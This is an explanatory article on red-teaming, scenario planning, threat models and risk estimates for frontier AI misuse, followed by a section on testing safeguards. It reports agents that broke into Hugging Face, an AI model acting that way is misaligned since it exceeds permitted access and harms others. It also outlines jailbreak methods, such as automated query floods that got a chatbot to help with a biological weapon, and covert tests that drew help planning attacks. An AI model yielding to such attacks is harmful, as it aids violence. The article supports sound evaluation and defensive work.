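# Red-teaming and scenario methods for assessing risks from advanced AI

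## What red-teaming and scenario methods are

Red-teaming and scenario methods are two ways of examining a danger before it has done harm. In red-teaming, people act as an adversary and try to make a system, a plan or an organisation fail. In scenario work, people describe one way the future could go and study the consequences. Soldiers, security consultants and oil companies used these methods long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). Red-teaming became prominent in AI in 2022 and 2023, and developers now apply it mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

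Officials may have to decide whether a new model needs restrictions, or whether hospitals should prepare for its misuse, while knowing only some of what the model can do and less of what people will do with it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways nobody predicted, and that the cause often remains unclear even after a failure. Misuse is harder still to observe, because the people who do it hide it and the worst cases may not have happened yet. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged in early 2025 that methods of evaluating AI had not kept pace with AI.

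### Four terms and one example

Red-teaming means testing a system, plan or organisation by playing an adversary who tries to make it fail or cause harm. A scenario is a structured account of one way the future could go, which people use to examine consequences and choices. It does not by itself assign a probability to that future. A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a given date. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people play decision-makers responding to an unfolding fictional crisis.

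Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and a health ministry worries that criminals will use it to attack hospitals. A red team would play the criminals and try to get past the model's safeguards, the measures (trained refusal, filters, account suspension) that stop it from giving harmful help. The team would then report which attempts worked and which did not. A forecaster would instead estimate a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance that such an attack closes an emergency department within a year.

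A scenario writer assumes, without estimating the likelihood, that the criminals get their help, that hospitals need six weeks to repair the flaw and that two attacks happen in the same week. She then works out that the region runs short of emergency beds on the third day. In a tabletop exercise, the ministry would put its own officials, some hospital managers and someone from the company in a room, tell them that the first hospital has lost its records, and ask what they would do. An hour later, the facilitator would tell them about the second hospital. They may discover that nobody present knows who can order the company to close an account.

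A ministry cannot learn from a red team's list of weaknesses whether criminals would exploit them, or from a forecast what to do on the third day of a crisis. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) separates the methods for this reason in its review of techniques from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. It classes scenario analysis as a way of identifying risks, and uses other tools to estimate likelihood, such as the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and collating expert forecasts.

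### Where the methods come from

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, an early nineteenth-century Prussian army game in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US government, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

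RAND also extended gaming from warfare to foreign policy. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, described a procedure that RAND's social scientists had developed over the previous five years. They valued it for education, for trying out strategies before they were used, and for finding research questions. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, gave a fuller account of how such a game ran. Teams played governments, and the organisers often opened with invented press releases about a building crisis. Each team wrote down its goals and its reading of the situation before play began, so that everyone could compare them afterwards with what had happened. In RAND's games, umpires ruled on whether moves were plausible, and a separate "nature" team introduced new events when play slowed. RAND's experimenters had first tried to put numerical values on political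 and economic factors, but gave that up early because it oversimplified the world. Present-day tabletop exercises, including those that RAND now runs on AI, use recognisably the same method.

In computing, red teams played the part of hackers. Majumdar and colleagues date the first red teams at the US National Security Agency to the 1980s, and describe the "tiger teams" that organisations hired in the 1990s to attack their own security. Penetration testing developed alongside these teams. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a network whose owner knows they are coming. In a full red-team engagement, the defenders get no warning, and the attackers may also try to enter the building and deceive the staff.

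Scenario planning has a separate history, though it also passes through RAND, where the physicist Herman Kahn worked through the likely consequences of nuclear war. Pierre Wack brought Kahn's way of thinking into business at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. Admirers credit his scenarios with preparing the company for two oil shocks, but that claim deserves some caution, because a firm that writes several scenarios will often find that one of them fits what happened. In the most common procedure, planners pick two driving forces and combine them. In Koessler and Schuett's example from the energy industry, combining a favourable or unfavourable supply of natural gas with an interventionist or hands-off government yields four scenarios. The planners then write a story for each scenario and look for the risks in it.

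CSET notes that the idea of an AI red team is several years older than the current wave of generative AI (systems that produce text or images). In 2022 several papers from AI developers used the label for attempts to draw harmful outputs from their own systems. ChatGPT appeared that November, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. In September 2023 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a workshop on red teaming to inform the UK government before its AI Safety Summit. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the discussion, reports that people across the AI community used the term loosely and that the method suited known risks better than unknown ones or those that build up slowly.

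### What a result proves

If a tester gets a model to give help that its safeguards should have stopped, the attack proves that a weakness exists, but not how much it matters. Sinha and colleagues repeat a common criticism that research on jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to break its own rules) often leaves out whether the same content was available through a web search. A jailbreak reported without that information can help a developer assess its filter, but is of little use to a health ministry assessing its hospitals.

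A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. According to CSET, red-teaming can show that a vulnerability exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts of one kind and all of them fail. The testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that such attempts succeed less than about 1 per cent of the time. But if the true rate were 0.1 per cent, an attacker who tried a thousand times would still have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The calculation also covers only the kind of attempt the testers made, so it puts no bound on the success rate of methods they did not think of.

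A red team's failure also means little if the test conditions prevented it from winning. The standard example is Millennium Challenge 2002, which Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls the most ambitious and costly US military simulation up to that time. It set US forces, with the capabilities planners expected five years later, against an unnamed adversary, and its outcome was meant to inform strategy and procurement. The red team then learned that the organisers had scripted the results so that the US side would win. AI testing has milder versions of this fault, such as too little time or testers who lack the relevant skills. Readers told that a model withstood red-teaming need to know who attacked it, for how long, and with what access.

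Red-team and scenario results both go out of date. CSET describes a red-team finding as a snapshot under specific conditions, which may no longer hold if the model, its safeguards or the red team changes. CSET also warns that listeners take the phrase "we will red-team this model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. Red-teaming only measures safety, and any improvement comes from what the developer does next.

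A scenario shows what follows if its assumptions hold. The imagined ministry learns that two attacks in one week would exhaust its emergency beds if repairs take six weeks. That is worth knowing even if the attacks are improbable, but the scenario doesn't show how likely they are. Detail makes the likelihood harder to judge, because each added step makes a story more vivid but less likely. Five steps that each have a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before, have about a 17 per cent chance of all happening. Koessler and Schuett note that there is little evidence that scenarios from this technique come true, and they advise against relying on them as predictions. They do see a use for scenarios as tripwires, which give a warning if events keep matching a dangerous scenario.

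Games and exercises test people's assumptions. Bloomfield, who favoured political games, thought their success in teaching was well established but their value for making policy was much more controversial. He wrote that senior scholars had found the games made them notice new elements of their own specialities. But he called predicting the future from a game the "ultimate temerity", partly because Americans playing foreign governments might not react as those governments would. A 1958 game that he helped run, about a coup in Poland, had ten teams and did not end in war. This single run shows only that a crisis on the line between the two blocs need not lead to war when these particular people play it.

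### The dispute over the word

People disagree about what "red-teaming" covers, which affects what an official can infer when a company says it has red-teamed its model. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a critical examination of a whole undertaking, including its plans and unspoken assumptions, but that in AI it has narrowed to a search for flaws in a finished model. They object to this narrowing for two main reasons. First, many failures start with decisions made before any code is written, so a team that arrives after the model exists is too late to ask whether the problem needed AI at all. Second, other failures arise from interactions between the model, its users and the organisation around it, and testing the model alone will not find them. The researchers therefore want red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement, by teams that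 include lawyers, policy staff and specialists in the field where the system is used.

Red teaming has historically included more than imitating an adversary. Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, counted surrogate adversaries as only one type of red team, alongside devil's advocates and independent advisory boards. All of them deliberately challenged the organisation that had set them up. A veteran of the red team at US Central Command, writing in War on the Rocks, likewise describes the job as an internal audit of thought that went beyond playing the enemy. The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) still covers challenging plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions generally. But the term has also had a narrower meaning. When NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National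 Defense University, reviewed a book by Zenko that used a wide definition, the reviewer warned readers that the more common definition was seeing a problem from an adversary's side.

Sinha and colleagues define red-teaming by its emulation of an attacker, and treat AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the model or in the ordinary software around it, so a team that tests only the model is not emulating a real attacker. AI testers also lack the cyber profession's structured threat modelling, written rules of engagement, maintained tools, and procedures for telling everyone affected about a flaw. The lack of disclosure procedures has practical consequences. Researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

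They base their claim that the two professions work separately on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the early stages of a cyber engagement, such as agreeing on the terms or scanning the target. This is suggestive, but published papers are a poor sample of what hired security teams do, and papers about attacking AI can be expected to focus on those attacks.

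Sinha and colleagues also describe the case against merging. Some researchers think AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own centres for reporting flaws, and that cyber procedures would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. This objection has some merit, because a programmer can often repair an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Developers also cannot withdraw a flawed version of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber teams have dealt with unfixable flaws before, in processors and in the protocol that routes internet traffic, by adding layers of defence around them.

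Critics also complain that much of what AI companies call red-teaming is not red-teaming in either sense. Koessler and Schuett think "boundary or stress testing" would be a better name for the 2022 work. CSET found that people also confuse red-teaming with elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) acknowledges that the field has no coherent theory, and infers from existing practice that the aim is to cover every kind of harm a system could cause.

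The two main camps both reject testing a model in isolation, but they disagree about whether a red team must play an adversary. Requiring one seems better for AI risk, provided that the target can be a plan or an organisation as well as a model. If the adversary is named, outsiders can check whether the test was realistic. They can't do that if red-teaming only means "critical thinking", and almost any meeting could count as that. However, requiring an adversary excludes harms that don't involve one, such as a hospital gradually coming to rely too much on a faulty system. Those harms need another method, and scenario work is one candidate.

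### The order of the work

The work runs from a question through a test, a scenario, an exercise and a report to a decision. The question needs an owner and a date, but members of the Defense Science Board's task force said that the red teams they had served on rarely received a clear statement of the objective. A threat model then makes the question testable by stating who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources, and where AI would help them. It helps to decide at this stage which results would call for action. One way is to use a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act.

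A red-team test may examine a model's safeguards or its uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they already have. The findings become assumptions in the scenario. For example, if the red team got past the safeguards in two days, the scenario writer can use that result to decide when criminals get the model's help, instead of inventing that point. Officials then work through the scenario in an exercise, and an after-action report records what they did, disputed and recommended.

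Once a red team reports its findings, someone has to decide what to do about them. The Defense Science Board saw some red teams lose their independence by working out what the sponsor wanted to hear, while others were so detached from decision-makers that nobody used their findings. The Board recommended a senior patron and a process that guarantees the findings serious and timely consideration, without obliging anyone to accept them.

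People can start at different points in this order. Scenario work may come first when nobody yet knows what to test. If the officials in the hospital exercise find that none of them can order an account closed, the ministry goes back to the beginning with a question about legal powers, which it can't resolve by testing the model further.

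## Choosing what to test: threat models and thresholds

An official who asks whether a new model could help terrorists has a reasonable worry, but testers can't answer the question in that form. Terrorists range from a lone student to an organisation with its own laboratory, and almost any tool that helps people write and plan would help them a little. To make the worry testable, the official needs a threat model, a comparison, and a result that would change what the government does. For the imagined health ministry, which fears attacks on hospitals, the choices might look like this:

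| Part of the question | The ministry's choice (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Actor | Groups of up to five people who can program but have never worked in security |
| Steps to harm | Decide to attack, learn how, carry out the attack, evade the defenders |
| Step where AI might help | Learning how |
| Comparison | Similar groups with a search engine and ordinary security software, but without the model |
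| Result that changes the decision | The share of groups that learn how at least doubles, in which case the ministry asks the company to restrict the model to vetted users |

The testers now have to find out whether access to the model at least doubles the share of such groups that learn how to mount the attack. They can design a trial to test this, and the ministry has already decided how it will respond to the result.

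The first three rows are the threat model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would also have the ministry write down what must be true before the attack can start and where existing defences might stop it.

Every choice in the table leaves something out. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is similarly narrow. It considers individuals or groups of up to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, who cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. It excludes anthrax attacks and state weapons programmes. Righetti chose these actors partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He suggests reading his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk, so it would be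 wrong to quote it as "the risk of AI bioterrorism".

A ministry also has to decide which misuses deserve a threat model. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) calls this "Stage 0" and suggests asking experts, studying how people misused earlier technologies, and working through existing lists of risks. None of these methods protects against a misuse that nobody thinks of. Analysts also tend to assume that adversaries will behave as the analysts themselves would. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that published encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

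AI developers' written policies do little to guard against overlooking a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies and gave most of them close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A sensible test plan would therefore set aside some time for experts to explore a model without a specific misuse in mind.

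### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry divide the investigation of a named misuse into three stages, whose initials name their framework. At the plausibility stage, researchers ask whether anyone could use the system for this purpose even once. At the performance stage, they ask how well the system works for that purpose. At the observed-use stage, they look for people who are using it this way.

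Evidence that a misuse is plausible usually comes from red-teamers who know the relevant field. They don't have to complete the harmful task, since success at a closely related harmless one may be enough. A failure proves less than a success, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training may bring out an ability that the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 finding that adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's answers. They recommend a safety margin, so that if a model falls just short and further training could plausibly close the gap, testers treat the misuse as plausible. If the model still fails after testers have trained it for the task, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability.

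Performance covers reliability, cost and ease of use, and above all whether the model beats the tools that people already have. Researchers can measure this with standard question sets, experiments or models of an attacker's costs. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few per cent less often, which suggests that someone could fake public opinion this way. Experiments on the gravest misuses have to be much more limited. Researchers can't ethically give a real propaganda agency a new model to see how the agency uses it, and trials that measure uplift have to use volunteers and safe substitutes.

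People easily mistake evidence that a threat is plausible for evidence of how well a model performs. In June 2023 a preprint described an exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The exercise attracted attention from policymakers and the press, but it included no comparison with an ordinary search engine, so it provided little evidence of how much the chatbots added. Later studies that made this comparison produced what Goldstein and Sastry call a messier picture.

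To document observed use, investigators need to establish who is misusing the system, for what, and how often. Developers can monitor accounts, journalists can interview criminals or read their forums, and researchers can compile databases of incidents. The cases they find may differ systematically from those they miss, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily make the findings more accurate. Developers also can't monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Patterns of misuse may also change as new models are released, because criminals who ignored last year's model may use the next one.

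The stages don't have to happen in order, since an incident after release can send red-teamers back to a misuse they had overlooked. How much evidence a ministry should demand before acting depends on the harm. It can wait until someone observes machine-written letters to politicians before acting on them. But if the harm is an epidemic, the misuse may not be observed until the epidemic has begun, so the ministry may have to act on a strong result on performance, or even on plausibility.

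### From a test result to an estimate of risk

If the ministry's trial shows that the model helps groups learn how to attack, that is a finding about capability. Touzet and colleagues stress that capability scores are only inputs to a risk model, because they leave out how attackers behave and what defences they face. A full risk model combines a scenario with estimates of how likely and how severe its events are.

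Engineers have long used a version of this called probabilistic risk assessment. They trace each pathway from a hazard to a harm, estimate the likelihood of every step, and combine the results. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), the method became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and the points where another safeguard would help. Analysts rely heavily on two kinds of diagram. They use fault trees to reason back from a harm to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and event trees to trace what follows an initial event as each defence holds or fails. Koessler and Schuett thought both were probably too simple, on their own, for catastrophic risks from AI, in which political and social events interact with technical ones.

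The arithmetic for a single pathway is short. With invented numbers, suppose that 100 groups a year try to attack a hospital. A fifth of them have the know-how, 5 per cent of those manage to execute the attack, and half of those evade the defenders for long enough to do harm:

100 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 successful attacks a year

If the model doubles the share with know-how to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the average number of successful attacks rises from 0.5 to 1.0 a year. If attacks succeed independently of one another, the chance of at least one success in a given year rises from about 39 per cent to about 63 per cent.

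Suppose the tests can place know-how only somewhere between 0.15 and 0.5. The result then ranges from 0.375 to 1.25 attacks a year. This range includes both the original estimate and the doubled one, so the tests can't show whether the model has met the ministry's condition for restricting it. More testing of know-how would narrow the range, but it may not be the best use of the money. If the rate of execution could be either 0.01 or 0.1, that uncertainty alone changes the result by a factor of ten, from 0.1 to 1.0 attacks a year, while the uncertainty about know-how changes it by a factor of a little over three.

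### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the steps gives the right answer only if each number describes the groups that completed the previous step. Testers often measure a different set of groups. For example, they might give the know-how to all 100 groups, find that 5 per cent can execute the attack, and use 0.05 in the calculation. But groups that acquire the know-how unaided are probably better at execution too. If 20 per cent of those 20 groups could execute the attack, against 1.25 per cent of the other 80, the average would still be 5 per cent. The 20 groups would then produce 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.0 successes a year, four times the first estimate.

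The same numbers also lower the estimate of what the model adds. If it gives know-how to 20 of the weaker groups, they contribute 20 × 0.0125 × 0.5 = 0.125 further successes. Doubling the share of groups with know-how therefore raises the total by about 6 per cent instead of 100 per cent. Ignoring the link between the steps makes the existing danger look too small and the model's contribution too large.

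Other links increase the model's contribution. A model that teaches people how to plan attacks may also help them carry them out, and doubling both steps in the original chain gives 2.0 successes instead of 1.0. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the barriers to bioterrorism to slices of Swiss cheese. No single barrier blocks every attempt, and removing two can weaken protection far more than removing one. Easier attacks may also attract more attackers. In Righetti's own model, AI help doubles the estimated share of science and engineering graduates who would attempt an attack in a given year.

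Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a criminal who sends deceptive emails and uses the first hundred failures to plan the next attempt. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually works. Touzet and colleagues also found that published efforts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. Koessler and Schuett's review includes one remedy, cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how events are correlated as well as how likely each one is. A simpler precaution is to write beside every number in the chain which group of people it describes.

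### Likelihood bands and recorded assumptions

AI lacks the data that made probabilistic risk assessment work in other fields. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the known failure rates of its generators and breakers, but nobody can break a frontier model into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They therefore ask assessors to place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, for example one order of magnitude wide, instead of estimating an exact probability. Assessors record their evidence, assumptions and reasoning for each risk pathway, and a workbook combines their estimates into a report card.

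An estimate's range can cross the boundary between two bands. If one band runs from 0.1 to 1 attack a year and the next from 1 to 10, the ministry's first estimate falls in the lower band, but its range of 0.375 to 1.25 extends into the higher one. Reporting only one band would hide this, so it is better to report both.

The record of assumptions may be more useful than the bands. In its chain, the ministry assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts, and perhaps that people can access it only through a service the company monitors. If the company later publishes the model's weights, an official who wasn't involved in the original assessment can see which assumption to revise.

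Righetti made such a calculation using a model with six parameters, including the number of people with relevant training and the deaths an epidemic would cause. He assumed a hypothetical test result in which AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps with planning. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attack would rise from 0.15 per cent (90 per cent range: 0.02 to 1.4 per cent) to 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13 per cent). The increase amounts to about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage, which would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety policy.

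### What forecasters expect from biological capabilities

Another way to get from test results to risk is to ask people for the final probability instead of building it up step by step. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, asked them how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change their answers.

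The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses problems in troubleshooting experiments. The median was 1.25 per cent in a separate scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4 per cent when the experts assumed that companies would keep their models' weights closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and that the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. On these medians, the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

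Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' conditional forecast of 1.5 per cent can't simply be taken as their real estimate now, because a conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. Someone told to assume an early success in virology may also infer that AI is advancing quickly in general, and raise the estimate for that reason.

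A later survey casts doubt on the conclusion. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, although the definition now also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The comparison is rough because the panels differed. The answers also varied widely, with a quarter at or below 0.005 per cent and a quarter at or above 1 per cent.

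Participants in the second survey also predicted the outcome of a laboratory trial before they saw it, which allowed a check on part of their reasoning. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI help would complete the main tasks, but only about 5 per cent did. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40 per cent. The participants who answered again after learning the result lowered their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. So a ministry shouldn't assume that people who know a subject well can estimate how much a model helps beginners in it, though Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single noisy result.

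### The charge of false precision

Because these estimates are so unstable, critics can object that putting numbers on such risks suggests a precision that nobody has. The upper end of Righetti's range for the present risk is 70 times the lower end, and an official who remembers only "0.15 per cent" would be misled about how much anyone knows. In his survey of the literature, Righetti also reports that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions, and that past data offer little check on forecasts of very rare events. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but warn of a bias towards numerical indicators, especially ones that look precise.

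They reply that numbers make the uncertainty and its sources easier to examine. An assessor who calls an attack "unlikely" may know as little as one who estimates 0.5 attacks a year, but a colleague can't tell from the word "unlikely" which step they disagree about. Numbers also help officials compare safeguards and decide what to study next, as the gap in the execution rate did for the ministry. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed Righetti's calculation, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. These levels were lower than his, but the proportional increase was similar. This is only mild support for his calculation, since they were reviewing his report rather than starting afresh.

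The reply works well for comparisons but less well for absolute judgements. If a government would tolerate at most a 1 per cent annual risk, it could not tell from an estimate of 0.15 to 13 per cent whether a model was acceptable. An honest report would put the range first, with its main assumptions, and give the central figure later or omit it.

### Thresholds and judgement

Developers avoid part of this difficulty by tying their commitments to capability thresholds, which they can test for, rather than to the risk a model creates. If a model reaches the threshold, certain safeguards must be in place. Stelling and colleagues think a company should commit to pausing development or release if they are not.

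OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, a model was High if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, such as by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains the upper level, Critical. With the right tools and access, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. In the ministry's chain, a High model might mainly increase the number of attempts, while a Critical one could supply much of the know-how and execution itself.

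The rating affects who gets access. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 to selected customers of its programme for authorised security work. On the same day, it opened the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, to every customer in the programme. It planned to give them all access to GPT-6 Cyber within weeks, so a Critical rating did not permanently restrict the model to a few users.

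Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides its chemical and biological thresholds by the kind of weapon. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. A trial in which novices try to reproduce a known virus provides evidence about CB-1, but evidence about CB-2 has to come from problems whose answers nobody has published.

The case for fixing thresholds in advance is that a company makes the promise before it has a finished product to sell, and outsiders can then check the promise and notice if it weakens. Current policies give them little to check. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies between 8 and 34 per cent, with a median of 18. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Under most policies, the company only "may consider"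 major steps such as a pause, or will act "as appropriate". Anyone can check this wording, but the scores need some caution because one of the researchers helped write the standard they applied, and they assessed documents rather than conduct.

Critics of fixed thresholds can point out that they go out of date when they are most needed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence on 18 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework that defined that level. The company may have been repairing rules that had failed to anticipate events, including the July incident in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But outsiders can't easily tell whether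 a change repairs the rules or weakens them unless the company publishes each change with its reason.

Case-by-case judgement can address risks that fixed thresholds don't cover, and it can be stricter than they are. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage from research to release and the use of safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. It also reports that the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI still judges its own product, and the document says only that its internal advisory group "may" review these decisions.

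It seems best to decide in advance which result triggers a review and which minimum safeguards follow, and to let case-by-case judgement add safeguards but not remove any. Someone other than the developer should decide whether a model has reached the trigger. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement like this, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with a limit that society has set. They note that all five safety-critical industries they studied combine probability estimates with firm requirements that don't depend on those estimates.

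The trigger must also allow for error in the test. If the ministry would not accept a know-how rate above 0.4, and its trials can underestimate the rate by a quarter, it should act once the measured rate reaches 0.3.

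## Testing a model's safeguards against misuse

Suppose the company assures the health ministry that its new model will refuse to help criminals attack hospitals. A safeguard test checks this by having people try to get that help, and measures how much effort they need and what help they get. It takes a different kind of trial to find out whether they would have done as well with a search engine.

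*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company has run such tests with outside experts since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It divides a campaign into choosing the team, choosing which version of the model the team gets, preparing the team's instructions and tools, and turning the findings into repeatable tests. If a government wants to rely on the result, somebody also has to check the harmful answers, tell the developer about them and test the fix.

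### Choosing the attackers

OpenAI's own staff usually pick the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and expect the model to have improved in particular areas. The outside experts then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4 the priorities included natural science and cybersecurity, while for DALL-E 3 the company had more need for experts on disinformation and bias in images. Ahmad and colleagues value outsiders for their specialist knowledge and their independence, which reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. Outsiders are less independent if the company selects and pays them.

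Experts can tell whether a harmful answer would work, which matters more as models improve because laypeople can no longer judge the answers. A crowd, such as entrants in a public prize contest, tries a wider variety of approaches in more languages. But organisers can't safely give a crowd the most dangerous questions, since every success would reveal the answer to a stranger.

The ministry's threat model concerns small groups who can program but have never worked in security. The ministry could recruit people like that to test the safeguards and see how far they get. Experts would probably get further, but their results may better predict what amateurs could do next year, because amateurs can copy a method once somebody publishes it. If the ministry can afford only one team, it should probably choose the experts.

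Testers can also automate the attack. A program, often another AI model, writes thousands of requests, and a second program grades the answers. Automation is good at finding variations on a known weakness, while people are better at noticing new kinds of weakness, and many teams use both. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of questions, and it eventually complied.

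Red-teaming can harm the people who do it. Testers have to think like attackers and read what the model produces, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. They also warn that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. A test report should therefore list the testers' outside interests as well as their qualifications.

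### Access, with or without the developer's help

The version that testers receive largely determines what they can find out. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

| Version | What a test can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early model without safeguards | What the model might do if every safeguard failed | Abilities that later training brings out, and the safeguards themselves |
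| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold | Filters and monitoring that the company has yet to add |
| Unreleased model with its main safeguards | Whether refusals and filters hold together | Account suspensions and other responses to detected misuse |
| Released product | Everything that a real user would face | Any chance to fix a weakness before criminals can use it |

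The ministry wants an answer before release, so it needs the third level, followed by a shorter test of the finished product. It needs the company's cooperation to get an unreleased model. The company can also turn off one safeguard at a time so that testers can see which ones prevent misuse. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given government researchers access to their models, and that the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

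A developer that cooperates with testers gains some influence over the test. When UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it used malicious queries OpenAI had provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026). Using the developer's queries saves time and ensures that they cover things the company has forbidden. However, a company can't supply queries about a misuse it has overlooked, so the testers should add some of their own.

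In a covert test, the testers pose as ordinary customers, so the developer can't prepare for them. The testers learn whether the developer notices suspicious accounts and how quickly it acts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, ran a covert test in spring 2026 and reported the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*.

Covert testers can't see why a platform acted as it did. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), two platforms removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO could not establish whether this was a safety measure or an error. Another platform suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended.

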